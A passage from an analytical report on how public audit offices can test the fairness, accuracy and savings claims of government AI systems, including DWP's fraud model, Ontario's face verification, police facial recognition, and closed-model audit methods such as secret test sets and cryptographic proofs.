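If *c* and *p* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, the share wrongly stopped must also differ, unless the model catches no fraud or never flags a legitimate request. The same model can therefore look fair on the measure an agency chooses and unfair on the one a critic chooses, without either making a mistake. DWP acknowledges a related difficulty, saying that nobody yet knows whether an effective fraud model could keep its two measures of disparity identical at all times.

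An auditor should calculate several measures and explain whose interests each reflects. Honest claimants care most about the share of legitimate requests the model stops. DWP did not publish that share for any group, or the share of fraud the model misses.

### Three times better than random selection

DWP argues that the model is proportionate because it is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. Caseworkers do review a random sample of the low-risk requests that the model passed. DWP combines this sample "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests, then compares the share of fraud in the mixed sample with the share among all flagged requests. Flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the mixed sample. If caseworkers found fraud in 5 per cent of the mixed sample, for example, they would have found it in 14.5 per cent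 of flagged requests.

Caseworkers would find some fraud whichever requests they checked, so without a random group for comparison, DWP could not tell how much of its success came from the model.

"Equal proportions" probably means that DWP sampled the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests, so the sample has the same mix as all requests. It cannot mean that half the sample was high-risk, because the sample would then contain at least half as much fraud as the flagged requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2. An auditor should confirm the sampling method, because the claim depends on it.

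Even if 2.9 is correct, it does not show how much of the fraud the model finds, because that also depends on how many requests the model flags. DWP withholds that number from its public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but the published ratios limit how high it can be. The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. Even if it flagged everyone in the older group, it flagged only about 2 per cent of the younger one. With the other age ratios, this means it flagged at most about 4 per cent of all requests. If those were 2.9 times as likely as average to be fraudulent, they contained at most about 12 per cent of the fraud. The model missed the other 88 per cent or more, although other controls may have stopped some of it.

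This limit also supports DWP's case. If the model flagged no more than 2 per cent of people aged 35 to 44, it flagged fewer than 6 per cent of those aged 55 to 65. The gap between the groups is large, but most people in both faced no fraud check triggered by the model.

DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million in the three years to March 2025, a small sum for a system that has attracted so much attention. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, wrote to MPs after a hearing that December and put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The NAO reported the £4.4 million as DWP's estimate and said that DWP could not give the model's cost because it could not separate the spending from its other data work. An auditor therefore cannot confirm that the model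 has saved money overall.

DWP also says that the model "contributed to" more than halving fraud in advances. It estimated this fraud at £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so the fall is uncertain. The model directly saves about £1.5 million a year, which could explain only a small part of a large fall. Schofield credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud.

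He also wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure the share of advances that are fraudulent. An auditor could ask why DWP cannot estimate that share from the sample behind the figure of 2.9. If the sample is too small or the checks are not thorough enough, that would weaken the claim about the model too. Otherwise, DWP could use the sample to estimate missed fraud for each age group and nationality.

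### Ontario's test on 214 people

DWP had more than a million requests to analyse, but an agency that has not yet launched its system has to rely on tests, which may include very few people from each group.

Ontario's government bought a face-matching system called the Document Verification Service from the Canadian payments company Interac. People who register for online government services will take a live video of themselves and smile or move their face to show that they are real. The province expects to extend the service to social assistance and health programmes, so if it often rejected people from some groups, it could delay their access to essential help.

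The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed two test reports from the vendor. The first, from November 2022, covered 214 people, a group that was "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians, according to the report. The second, from February 2023, described a test of whether the system could detect attempts to fool it, such as a person using someone else's picture. That test covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. Ontario's directive on AI requires representative testing, but the ministry had not challenged either report. At the time of the audit, the ministry had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after the launch.

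A sample of 214 people can prove little about a minority. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the sample has about 11 members. If the system's true error rate for that group were 24 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.76 to the power 11) of recognising all 11. A perfect result is therefore compatible with the system rejecting almost one in four members of the group.

As in the chatbot calculation, ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent in a group takes a sample of about 300 of its members, with no errors among them. A random sample of the public would need about 6,000 people to include that many, so it is much cheaper to recruit 300 people from each group deliberately. Comparing two groups takes more people, about 1,140 in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2 and 4 per cent.

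The auditors did not run the system, and their report gives no error rates for any group. They showed that the vendor's tests had not established that the system was fair, but not that it was unfair. The ministry says it has since adopted testing with diverse users as part of a phased launch, and lets people prove their identity in person instead. The auditors have not verified these claims but plan to do so in their two-year follow-up.

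In-person checks could provide the evidence that the early tests lacked. If the system rejects someone online and staff then confirm that person's identity at a counter, the rejection was a mistake. The ministry could count these mistakes by age and, with people's consent, by ethnicity. This count would miss people who gave up after the first rejection, so an auditor should also ask how many did.

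### The disparity and its justification

An auditor with good data can establish whether a system flags or rejects one group more often than another, how often it is wrong about each, and whether chance could explain the gap. Two auditors with the same records should get the same answers, but they could still disagree about whether the gap is acceptable. British law allows some practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage if they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court decides whether a practice meets that test, and ministers and Parliament decide how much inconvenience to honest claimants to accept in order to stop fraud.

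Auditors can still check the facts behind those decisions. DWP says that a flag delays a legitimate payment by a median of one day. A median does not show how long the worst delays last, so the auditor should ask for those figures and check whether the delays fall mainly on the groups that the model flags too often. The median also covers only requests that caseworkers approved, so it leaves out honest people whom they wrongly refused.

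The auditor can also examine the alternatives. DWP compares its model with doing nothing, checking everybody and random selection. Trendall quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who thinks the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Comparing the model with a different one would be a stricter test. Age is the only protected characteristic that DWP's model uses, and DWP says it does so because age can affect the size of an advance. An auditor with access to the data could ask DWP to train a version without age, run both on the same past requests, and compare how much fraud each finds and how many legitimate requests each stops.

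Suppose the version without age saved 5 per cent less money but halved the gap for people aged 55 to 65. At current savings, using it would cost taxpayers about £73,000 a year in missed fraud. The auditor could report that figure, and ministers would have to decide whether to accept the loss in return for the smaller gap.

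## Testing systems whose inner workings are closed to the auditor

DWP can retrain its fraud model without age as an input and compare the results. An agency that rents a closed product usually cannot do this, and the vendor may refuse to show an auditor anything beyond the screen that staff use. Auditors have five alternatives to inspecting such a system directly, and each requires them to trust something different.

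| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | What the auditor must trust | Claims it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | New cases with known answers | The system's answer to each case | That the test used the everyday version and settings | Accuracy and fairness, for cases like those tried |
| Stored decisions and logs | Past cases and what later proved true | Error rates in real use | That the records are complete | Existence, compliance, accuracy and fairness |
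| On-site inspection | The auditor's questions and programs | Notes and results, but no copy of the model | That the model on show is the one in use | Compliance with design rules, and causes of errors |
| Independent laboratory | The vendor's closed software and the laboratory's data | Error rates, often by group | That the agency's set-up resembles the laboratory's | Accuracy and fairness of the software alone |
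| Cryptographic proof | A locked model and a test set | A score and a proof of it | The test data and the proof software | Accuracy and fairness on that test set |

None of the five can settle a savings claim on its own.

### A test set the vendor has never seen

Suppose a welfare department rents a model that flags suspicious claims. The auditor writes enough test claims to give the required precision, bases them on closed cases whose outcome is certain, and keeps them secret until the test. Department staff then run the claims through the system while the auditor watches and records its version and settings. The auditor takes the results away and checks them against an answer key the department has not seen.

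Keeping test questions secret matters because a vendor that knows them can prepare answers. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (July 2020) explains that independent testers withhold their photographs from developers because software is best tested on faces it has not seen before. By contrast, Ontario's buyers of AI scribes gave the vendors the recordings and let them produce the notes unobserved.

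If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can store the test claims as soon as staff submit them, so the auditor should use each set only once. Mixing the test claims with real ones would stop the vendor from treating them differently, provided that staff can remove the test claims before anybody acts on the results.

The auditor can also submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's nationality. If the score changes, the model is using nationality. If it doesn't, the model may still flag foreigners more often because of other details in their claims, and the auditor needs real cases to check for this.

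### What stored decisions can show

If the agency keeps its own logs, an auditor can calculate error rates on real cases from them without the vendor's help.

Missing log records are the main danger. An auditor can look for them by comparing the log with a separate count, such as the one on the vendor's invoices. If the vendor billed for 43,000 searches and the log contains 40,000, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 3,000.

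Logs are more useful if they include the model's scores as well as its final results. An auditor can use the scores to work out how a different threshold would have changed the results, without running the model again.

British police could use such an analysis. They search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs raised the threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next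 month.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* puts the number of searches at about 25,000 a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would reduce the searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500 a month. The seriousness of the forces' complaint depends on how many of the other 10,500 had found the right person. An auditor with the scores and investigation outcomes could estimate how many searches would find the right person and how many the wrong one at each threshold, and ministers could then choose a threshold.

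### Inspection on the premises

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its parameters. They might work in a secure room or send their programs through a restricted connection, under a legal duty of confidentiality. Public auditors already work in similar ways, as NAO staff do at HMRC.

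Inspection is most useful for claims about design, such as a vendor's statement that its model does not use nationality. It can also show why a system makes mistakes, as it did when the Dutch inspectors read the probation service's code.

The vendor could show the auditor a different model from the one in use. To detect this, the auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the model file they were shown with that of the file on the live server. The fingerprint is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The vendor may also want to check the auditor's notes for trade secrets. The parties should agree beforehand who decides what the auditor may take away, because a vendor with the final say could also remove unwelcome findings.

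### A laboratory for closed software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers volunteer their products, and NIST runs them on its own photographs without examining how the software works. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation on NIST's work, Patrick Grother (2026) notes that the tests protect vendors' intellectual property and are not a certification.

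The software compares two photographs and calculates a similarity score. The system's owner sets a threshold, and the software reports a match if the score is above it. It can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each product's highest and lowest false positive rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. To compare products fairly, NIST sets each one's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. Each pair consists of good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. For false negatives, NIST compares portraits with poorer photographs from airport immigration desks and uses a stricter threshold.

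In its July 2020 report, GAO relied on NIST's tests of 189 mostly commercial facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers. False positive rates were generally lowest for white men and highest for black women. Among products that compare one face with another, the rates differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. A few products that search a whole gallery of faces had no detectable difference.

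GAO's conclusion that the worst product could be over 100 times "more accurate" on white men is misleading. If software wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of white men and 1 in 1,000 pairs of black women, its error rate is 100 times higher for the women, but it still tells the two people apart in 99.9 per cent of the women's pairs, compared with 99.999 per cent of the men's.

Without seeing any vendor's code, GAO could use the NIST results to refute any general claim that face recognition works equally well for everyone, but not to confirm a claim about a particular agency's system. In GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), NIST officials cautioned that a laboratory test "will not predict performance exactly", because the people using the real system will be different. GAO distinguished laboratory tests from scenario tests, in which volunteers use a mock-up of the real setting,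 and from operational tests of the complete system where it is used.

### Why laboratory results may not carry over

US Customs and Border Protection uses face matching to confirm who is leaving the country by air. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (September 2020) examined an operational test by a separate unit of the agency. The system correctly matched 98 per cent of travellers, above the required 90 per cent, and wrongly matched about 9 in 100,000. But it photographed only about 80 per cent of the travellers it was meant to cover, below the required 97 per cent, because cameras failed and airline staff let some people, such as families, skip the check. If the 98 per cent applies to those photographed, the system confirmed the identity of about 78 per cent of the travellers it was meant to cover.

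GAO's auditors also watched five flights. On one, the system could not match about a quarter of the travellers, even after repeated attempts, and officials blamed the cameras and lighting at the gate. They then found similar problems on other flights at that airport. The agency already reviewed two random flights per airport each week, but these reviews did not automatically alert officials to poor performance. By July 2022 officials were dropping the 97 per cent target, partly because airlines take part voluntarily, according to a later GAO report.

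NIST had agreed to test an algorithm "similar" to the border agency's, but a similar algorithm, even another version of the same software, may have different errors. The British police used version 5.5 of the German company Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its later versions were more accurate and much less biased. An auditor who relied on test results for the newest version could have overestimated the police system's accuracy and underestimated its bias. Grother also warns about old software, giving the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Products from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily, but two from 2014 failed.

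The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew that their facial recognition software had done well in NIST's tests, but still commissioned the UK's National Physical Laboratory to test it in operational conditions. The forces' *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that at some thresholds, the live system shows no statistically significant differences between groups. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, black people had significantly more false positives than white or Asian people at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58. There were only eight false positives at 0.60 to 0.62, and none at 0.64 or above. Eight are too few to show that the system treats the groups equally, so the result at 0.60 to 0.62 is weak evidence of fairness. An auditor also needs to know which threshold the police use.

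*The people searched for.* NPL (2025) later tested the exact version in the national police database. Infosecurity Magazine reports false positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. The last figure combines a rate of 0.4 per cent for black men with one of 9.9 per cent for black women. If 80 per cent of searches for black suspects were for men, the combined rate would be 2.3 per cent, even with the rate for each sex unchanged.

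When software compares a face with thousands of others, a small error rate per comparison can become a large one for the whole search. If each comparison has a chance *f* of a false match, the chance of at least one in a gallery of *N* people is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 1,000 people of the same group in the gallery, a rate of 3 in 100,000 gives a 3 per cent chance of a false match, and a rate ten times higher gives 26 per cent. NIST warns that some search products work differently, so they need their own tests.

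Auditors can't use any of this unless they know which product the agency uses. Fourteen federal agencies told GAO they used face recognition in criminal investigations. All 14 had also used systems owned by non-federal bodies, but only one knew which of those systems its employees used.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested eight of its own uses of face recognition and capture. MeriTalk reports that matching at the border agency succeeded for 98 per cent of volunteers with darker skin and more than 99 per cent of those with lighter skin. These tests are closer to real use than NIST's, but the department was testing itself, so an auditor should repeat some of them.

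### Proofs about a hidden model

A vendor can also use cryptography to prove that a model reached a certain score without revealing the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, explain the components. An auditor could use them to test a fraud model as follows:

1. The vendor locks in its model by calculating a commitment, *c* = Commit(*h*; *r*), where *h* is the model and *r* is a random number. The auditor cannot work out the model from *c*, and the vendor cannot later pretend that *c* belongs to another model.
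2. The auditor sends the vendor fresh test claims with the correct answers.
3. The vendor runs the model on them and calculates the score, such as the share of honest claims wrongly flagged in each group.
4. The vendor's software produces a proof that the model behind *c* gets that score on those claims.
5. The auditor's software checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.
6. When the model is in use, the vendor supplies a proof with each decision that the model behind *c* made it.

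A zero-knowledge proof of a model's score must have three properties. An honest vendor can always produce one that the auditor's software accepts (completeness). A dishonest vendor has almost no chance of passing off a false score (soundness). The auditor learns nothing about the model beyond the truth of the statement being proved (zero knowledge). In many of these systems, the vendor's software turns the model's arithmetic into equations, and the auditor's software checks random combinations of them, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The auditor therefore does not have to repeat the whole calculation, but the vendor has to do much more computation.

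The order of the first two steps is essential because, as Luck and colleagues found, a vendor that knows the test data in advance can build a model that passes the audit but performs badly on new cases. The proof would still be mathematically valid because it covers only the test data. The auditor therefore needs new test data for each audit, as with an ordinary secret test set.

Of the nine proof schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, four certify accuracy, four certify some form of fairness and one certifies privacy. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a developer prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset with XGBoost, a common method that combines many small decision trees, without revealing the data or the model. An auditor could use this to check whether a vendor followed its stated training method, but not whether the hidden data represented the public.

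*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the approach to large language models. The vendor can prove the value of a metric such as the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a given text. This does not prove that a chatbot gives correct tax advice. To prove that, the parties would first need a formula for checking whether an answer is correct, which is easy to write for a yes-or-no fraud flag but difficult for a paragraph of advice.

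The main obstacle is how much time and computing power these proofs take. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that researchers had demonstrated proofs for small models, but that for the most advanced models both requirements were still orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially practical. None of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs. Many models that score benefit claims or tax returns are much smaller than a chatbot, so audit offices are more likely to try proofs on those.

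No audit office is known to have used such a proof in a published audit. An auditor who can run a secret test on the agency's machines gets the same kind of score with fewer resources. The proof adds certainty about which model produced the score. It can also reduce the public's dependence on the auditor because, as *zkLLMPoT* points out, other people can check a proof without matching the vendor's computing power. They would still have to trust that the test cases were realistic and the answer key was right.

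### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which shows auditors only a system's inputs and outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a modern AI system accepts, so they may miss rare failures. They also cannot study a component separately, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers. Their results depend on which inputs they choose, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

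Auditors with full access to a model can search for failures more efficiently by using its internal calculations to find inputs likely to cause them. They can also retrain it slightly to check for harmful abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

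*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives auditors concrete evidence about the system, works for any type of model, and avoids some of the risks of revealing more. This position is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say, since the minimum may not be enough to verify every claim.

Public auditors often need to check a narrow statement about one use, such as "the model wrongly flags fewer than 5 per cent of honest claims". They can estimate such a rate reliably from a random sample of real claims, however complicated the model is, without finding every possible failure. Auditors also have a legal right to see many of the agency's documents and logs, so they may already have much of the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues want.

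Casper and colleagues are right about claims that a system will never do something. If a department says its chatbot cannot reveal personal data, an auditor can refute this with one counterexample but cannot confirm it by asking thousands of questions. The Dutch inspectors could try every combination of inputs to the probation software because it used only 13 characteristics, but a chatbot has too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor without deeper access should report that such a claim remains unproven.

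A system may also behave differently under test than in use, so auditors should compare test results with logs of real cases.

### Relying on outside specialists

Few audit offices could run NIST's tests or check a cryptographic proof, but auditing standards allow them to use other people's work. Under the Yellow Book, US auditors must assess whether a specialist is qualified and independent. If they rely on another auditor's work, they must also check that its scope, quality and timing suit their question. INTOSAI's standards have similar rules, and the audit office remains responsible for its conclusions. An auditor who cites a laboratory's error rate therefore needs to find out which version of the system the laboratory tested, on whose faces and at what threshold.

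GAO's work on the FBI shows how much the quality of outside evidence can vary. GAO's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016) found that the FBI had tested its face search only with lists of 50 candidates, although users could ask for as few as two, and had not assessed how often the search made errors. GAO recommended testing every list size and measuring the false positive rate. A federally funded research centre commissioned by the FBI reported in December 2017 that the search found the right person often enough at every list size.

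The centre did not specifically measure how often the search produced false matches. GAO still closed the recommendation, noting NIST's view that the test suited a system in which a person reviews every candidate. Human review is a reason to tolerate more false matches, but it does not show how many there are.

GAO had also asked the FBI to check the accuracy of the outside systems it searched, including the states' systems. The FBI surveyed its partners. Thirteen of 21 state agencies replied, none raised concerns, and GAO closed that recommendation too. The survey could identify which products the states used, but the absence of complaints is self-attestation and provides little evidence about error rates. If the FBI had obtained the name and version of each product, an auditor could have looked for a matching NIST result.

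The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, employ people who know how to test advanced models. They could help an audit office design a secret test or examine the model behind a government chatbot. But they concentrate on security and dangerous abilities, and a specialist in cyberattacks may know little about how a welfare department decides benefit claims. Both institutes also belong to the executive branch, whose claims the auditor is checking. That does not rule them out, since NIST is also part of the executive branch and has published unwelcome results for years, but the auditor should choose the question and have the right to publish the answer.

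A body that commissions a test can delay the release of bad results even if the laboratory is honest. In the case of the police database, NPL's work for the Home Office exposed the bias, and police chiefs knew of the problem in September 2024, but the Home Office did not publish the test results until December 2025. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not previously been told of the problem, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. An audit office can avoid this by commissioning the test itself. It can also use its access rights to ask departments for every laboratory report they hold, including unpublished ones.

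## Whether audit offices have the skills, time and power to follow through

An audit office that commissions its own laboratory test of an AI system needs staff who can specify the test, question the result and press the agency to act on it. It also needs to publish its findings before the agency replaces the system.

### Who would do the technical work

The National Audit Office's (NAO) 2026 AI strategy sets a timetable for learning to audit AI. The NAO plans a small number of case studies in 2026–27 and consistent methods for its priority audits from 2027 to 2029. It expects to examine AI routinely in its audits between 2030 and 2035, although a list of actions in the same strategy gives the date as 2028–29. By either date, departments will have been using AI in live services for years.

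The NAO's first action is to set up a working group on how its methods and skills should change. The NAO will give all staff basic AI training in 2026–27 and revise its workforce plans the following year, after the group has made its recommendations. Its actions and success measures include no targets for how many AI specialists to hire or how many AI audits to complete. One measure is "an increasing number" of credible audits, which an increase from one audit to two would meet.

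The National Audit Office already has some of the skills it needs. About two-thirds of its roughly 1,100 staff are chartered accountants or training to be, but it also employs data scientists. It reports that 26 per cent of its value-for-money studies in 2025–26 used advanced data analysis. Staff who can analyse a large set of benefit payments can also calculate a fraud model's error rates by age group.

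GAO has a science and technology team, which gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in one year, according to Dodaro (2025), who then headed the office. It also has an Innovation Lab that pilots AI tools. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) says the office restored the post of chief technology officer in June 2026. The strategy is mainly about GAO's own use of AI, but it also commits GAO to training staff in the latest methods for auditing agencies' AI. GAO was still developing its AI courses in August 2026.

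GAO is shrinking. Brown (2026) told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that even if Congress granted the full request, the office would have 3,210 full-time posts in 2027, 10.2 per cent fewer than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Work that Congress requests or requires takes up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources, which leaves the equivalent of at most about 160 posts for subjects GAO chooses itself. GAO may therefore never test an important fraud model unless a legislator asks it to.

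Research on audit offices' AI capacity mostly measures their use of AI rather than their ability to audit it. An office can use AI to sort invoices without having anyone who could find a fault in a welfare department's model. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* summarises a May 2026 paper based on consultations with 15 audit institutions, of which ten had a formal AI strategy and 13 had at least one AI tool in regular use. The paper itself, OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, lists limited technical expertise among the main obstacles even to using AI.

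*Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) lists plausible obstacles to auditing algorithms: little past experience, few manuals and too few trained auditors. Drawing on the five-office white paper, it says auditors need to understand the principles of machine learning, common programming languages and cloud computing. It also says audit offices have not yet explored this area, which is too strong, since the Dutch office had audited nine algorithms by 2022.

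Not every AI audit needs all of that. An auditor needs to know tax law to mark a tax chatbot's answers, and needs to read a procurement file to check whether a buyer saw test results. An audit office does need specialists to read code, design a secret test set or judge whether a vendor's laboratory result applies to an agency's system. A small team of them could serve the whole office if other auditors knew when to call on it. Such a team may be hard to recruit. Participants in a 2021 GAO round table said that federal pay for digital staff could not compete with the private sector and that hiring was slow.

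### Audits are slower than updates

GAO's DOGE review took 18 months, and several agencies withheld records during it. Audits can take that long even without such disputes. SAI Israel's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) presents a joint audit of governments' readiness for AI, which 12 audit offices, including those of France, Italy and Poland, carried out between May 2024 and December 2025. The offices shared one set of questions, so none had to design its own, but the work still took about 20 months.

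If a vendor updates a fraud model every three months and auditors test it halfway through an 18-month audit, the vendor will have updated it three more times by the time they publish. The Canadian tax agency retired its old chatbot within weeks of the audit report.

Rules can change during an audit too. In November 2024, GAO began compiling a list of the federal government-wide requirements for AI. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI, which contained more than 100 requirements, and in April OMB replaced its two memos on using and buying AI. In September, GAO published a list of 94 requirements, current as of July. Auditors can update a list of rules as they write, but if a model changes, they have to retest it.

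One remedy is a shorter audit with a narrower question. Two people could mark 385 chatbot answers in a week, and the office could publish soon after the agency had checked the facts. This works best when auditors need nothing from the agency, since GAO must follow a formal procedure lasting at least 40 days before it can sue for a record. Auditors can also rarely tell from a quick test why the results came out as they did. The Canadian auditors learned only through a longer audit that the agency judged its telephone staff more on call length and timekeeping than on accuracy. Brown expects AI to speed up parts of GAO's audits, but it won't make a reluctant agency respond sooner.

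Auditors could also repeat a short test at regular intervals, so that the latest result is never very old. The second round costs less because most of the answer key already exists. But if the NAO tested ten systems every quarter, it would have 40 sets of results to check and publish each year, on top of about 60 value-for-money reports. It could repeat tests this way only for a few systems that affect many people.

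The third remedy is to make agencies publish their own test results on a fixed schedule, stating which version they tested, and to have auditors check the results. Annual accounts already work this way. Checking results takes much less work than producing them. For example, if 5 per cent of the chatbot answers an agency marked as correct are actually wrong, an auditor who re-marks a random sample of 60 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

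Under this remedy, auditors might still report late. The NAO certified 64 per cent of government accounts before Parliament's 2025 summer recess, against a target of 70 per cent. An agency that chooses its own measures can also leave out the most revealing one, as DWP did by not publishing how often legitimate requests were wrongly stopped. Legislators would therefore have to specify the measures, and auditors would still need to run occasional tests with their own questions. But this is the most practical of the three remedies for systems that handle thousands of similar cases, because the agency does the repetitive work and can publish a result for every update.

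### What happens after a finding

The American, British, Canadian and Dutch audit offices cannot order an agency to switch a system off. Audit institutions in countries such as Spain, France and Morocco have judicial powers, but Genaro-Moya and colleagues note that these exist mainly to recover misused public money, so they would be of little use against a model that was properly paid for but often wrong.

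Legislators can do more. The NAO supported 57 hearings of the Committee of Public Accounts in 2025–26, up from 37 the year before, and officials have to answer the committee's questions in public. Congress can turn a recommendation into law, and Brown counted more than 30 provisions in the 2026 spending bills that drew on GAO's work. An auditor's finding also has more effect if a rule already sets a consequence for it. Under OMB's 2025 memo, agencies must stop using high-impact AI that fails the minimum practices, so if GAO found such a failure, the agency would have to comply, obtain a waiver or argue that the system is not high-impact.

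After the audit of nine algorithms in the Netherlands, the state secretary for digitisation quickly promised to work with the audited organisations on the shortcomings and to tell parliament about any further measures before the summer recess of 2022. But the Netherlands Court of Audit thought the replies from the police and the migration service seemed to conflict with these intentions, and it called on the minister responsible for both to make them address the risks. A promise from the minister who coordinates digital policy may achieve little if another minister runs the service.

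The Dutch probation service went further and stopped using its risk algorithm after inspectors found errors in the code, possibly because the inspectors had shown that the scores were wrong, while the Court had mainly shown that controls were missing. Two cases are too few to establish this, but officials can defend a system with poor paperwork more easily than one that miscalculates.

Agencies have been slow to carry out GAO's largest set of AI recommendations. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, mostly about correcting AI inventories and meeting existing requirements. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of them (11 per cent), and 16 of the 19 agencies had carried out none.

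| Recommendations | Period in which the auditors made them | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, federal AI requirements | December 2023 | 11% by July 2025 |
| GAO, cybersecurity | Since 2010 | About 84% by August 2025 |
| NAO, all value-for-money and similar work | April 2019 to March 2025 | 69% |

The gap exists partly because agencies had 19 months to act on the AI recommendations, but up to 15 years to act on the cybersecurity ones. Agencies also made some progress later. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI uses did not contain all the required information until January 2026.

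### Accepted, closed and solved

An agency can accept a recommendation, meaning that it agrees to act, and then miss the deadline without much consequence. According to GAO, the Department of Commerce agreed to correct its AI inventory by the end of September 2024, and the Department of Agriculture promised to do the same by 1 December. Neither had carried out the recommendation by July 2025. The British government accepted 1,655 of the NAO's 1,716 recommendations in full or in part. It had carried out 1,178 and was working on 401, which seems to leave about 76 that it had accepted but was not working on.

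Auditors *close* a recommendation as implemented when they decide that the agency has done what they asked, but even then the change may not last. GAO recommended that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI policy guidance. OMB disagreed, arguing that President Biden's new order on AI already listed its tasks and deadlines. In July 2024, GAO decided that the order fully met the recommendation and closed it. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, but GAO still counted the recommendation among the four carried out by July 2025. The count is correct about what OMB had done by 2024, but a reader could easily assume that the roadmap still existed.

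A problem is *solved* only when the service improves. In GAO's review of AI purchases, four agencies agreed to record the lessons they learned. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) explains that all four recommendations depend on changes to internal policy, so GAO could close them once the agencies had new policies. To find out whether the problem was solved, an auditor would have to check whether officials making later purchases had read the lessons and avoided the same mistakes. The share of recommendations carried out, such as 69 per cent, does not measure this.

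Auditors who press too hard may also risk having their legislature cut their budgets. In 2025 members of the House of Representatives tried to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and to bar it from suing over money the administration had withheld. Dodaro warned that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs, 63 per cent of the workforce, and reverse Congress's effort to build up technical expertise, MeriTalk reports. The attempt failed, according to ArcaMax.

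### Adviser, user and auditor

GAO and the NAO also advise agencies on how to manage AI, and later audit them against similar standards. GAO has suggested that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which it audits, use GAO's AI framework. The NAO's 2026 guide gives departments' audit committees questions to ask about AI strategy, data, security and pilots.

GAO justifies publishing its framework by arguing that organisations need to know how auditors will evaluate their AI. An agency that learns in advance that it must document its data can do so while building the system, which takes far less work than reconstructing the records afterwards. Audit offices sometimes write missing standards themselves. The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit drew up its own in consultation with government organisations.

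The objection to auditors giving advice is that they may find it hard to criticise that advice later. If a department follows the National Audit Office (NAO) guide and its system still fails, the NAO has a reason to blame the way the department applied the guide. A department that wasted money on an AI pilot could also quote the guide and a March 2026 letter in its defence. In the guide, the NAO calls it "a major flaw" to judge experiments by the same value-for-money test as established technology. In the letter, the Comptroller and Auditor General and the Chancellor of the Exchequer jointly encouraged departments to innovate.

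The letter does require departments to have safeguards and learn lessons promptly, and an auditor can judge a failed pilot against those conditions. The NAO's AI strategy is more awkward, because it counts "greater influence on government adoption of AI-enabled services" as a measure of success. Influence could mean persuading a department to drop a bad project, but an office that promotes adoption will find it harder to report that a department should never have bought a system. The NAO could avoid this problem by measuring whether its advice leads to better decisions, including decisions not to use AI.

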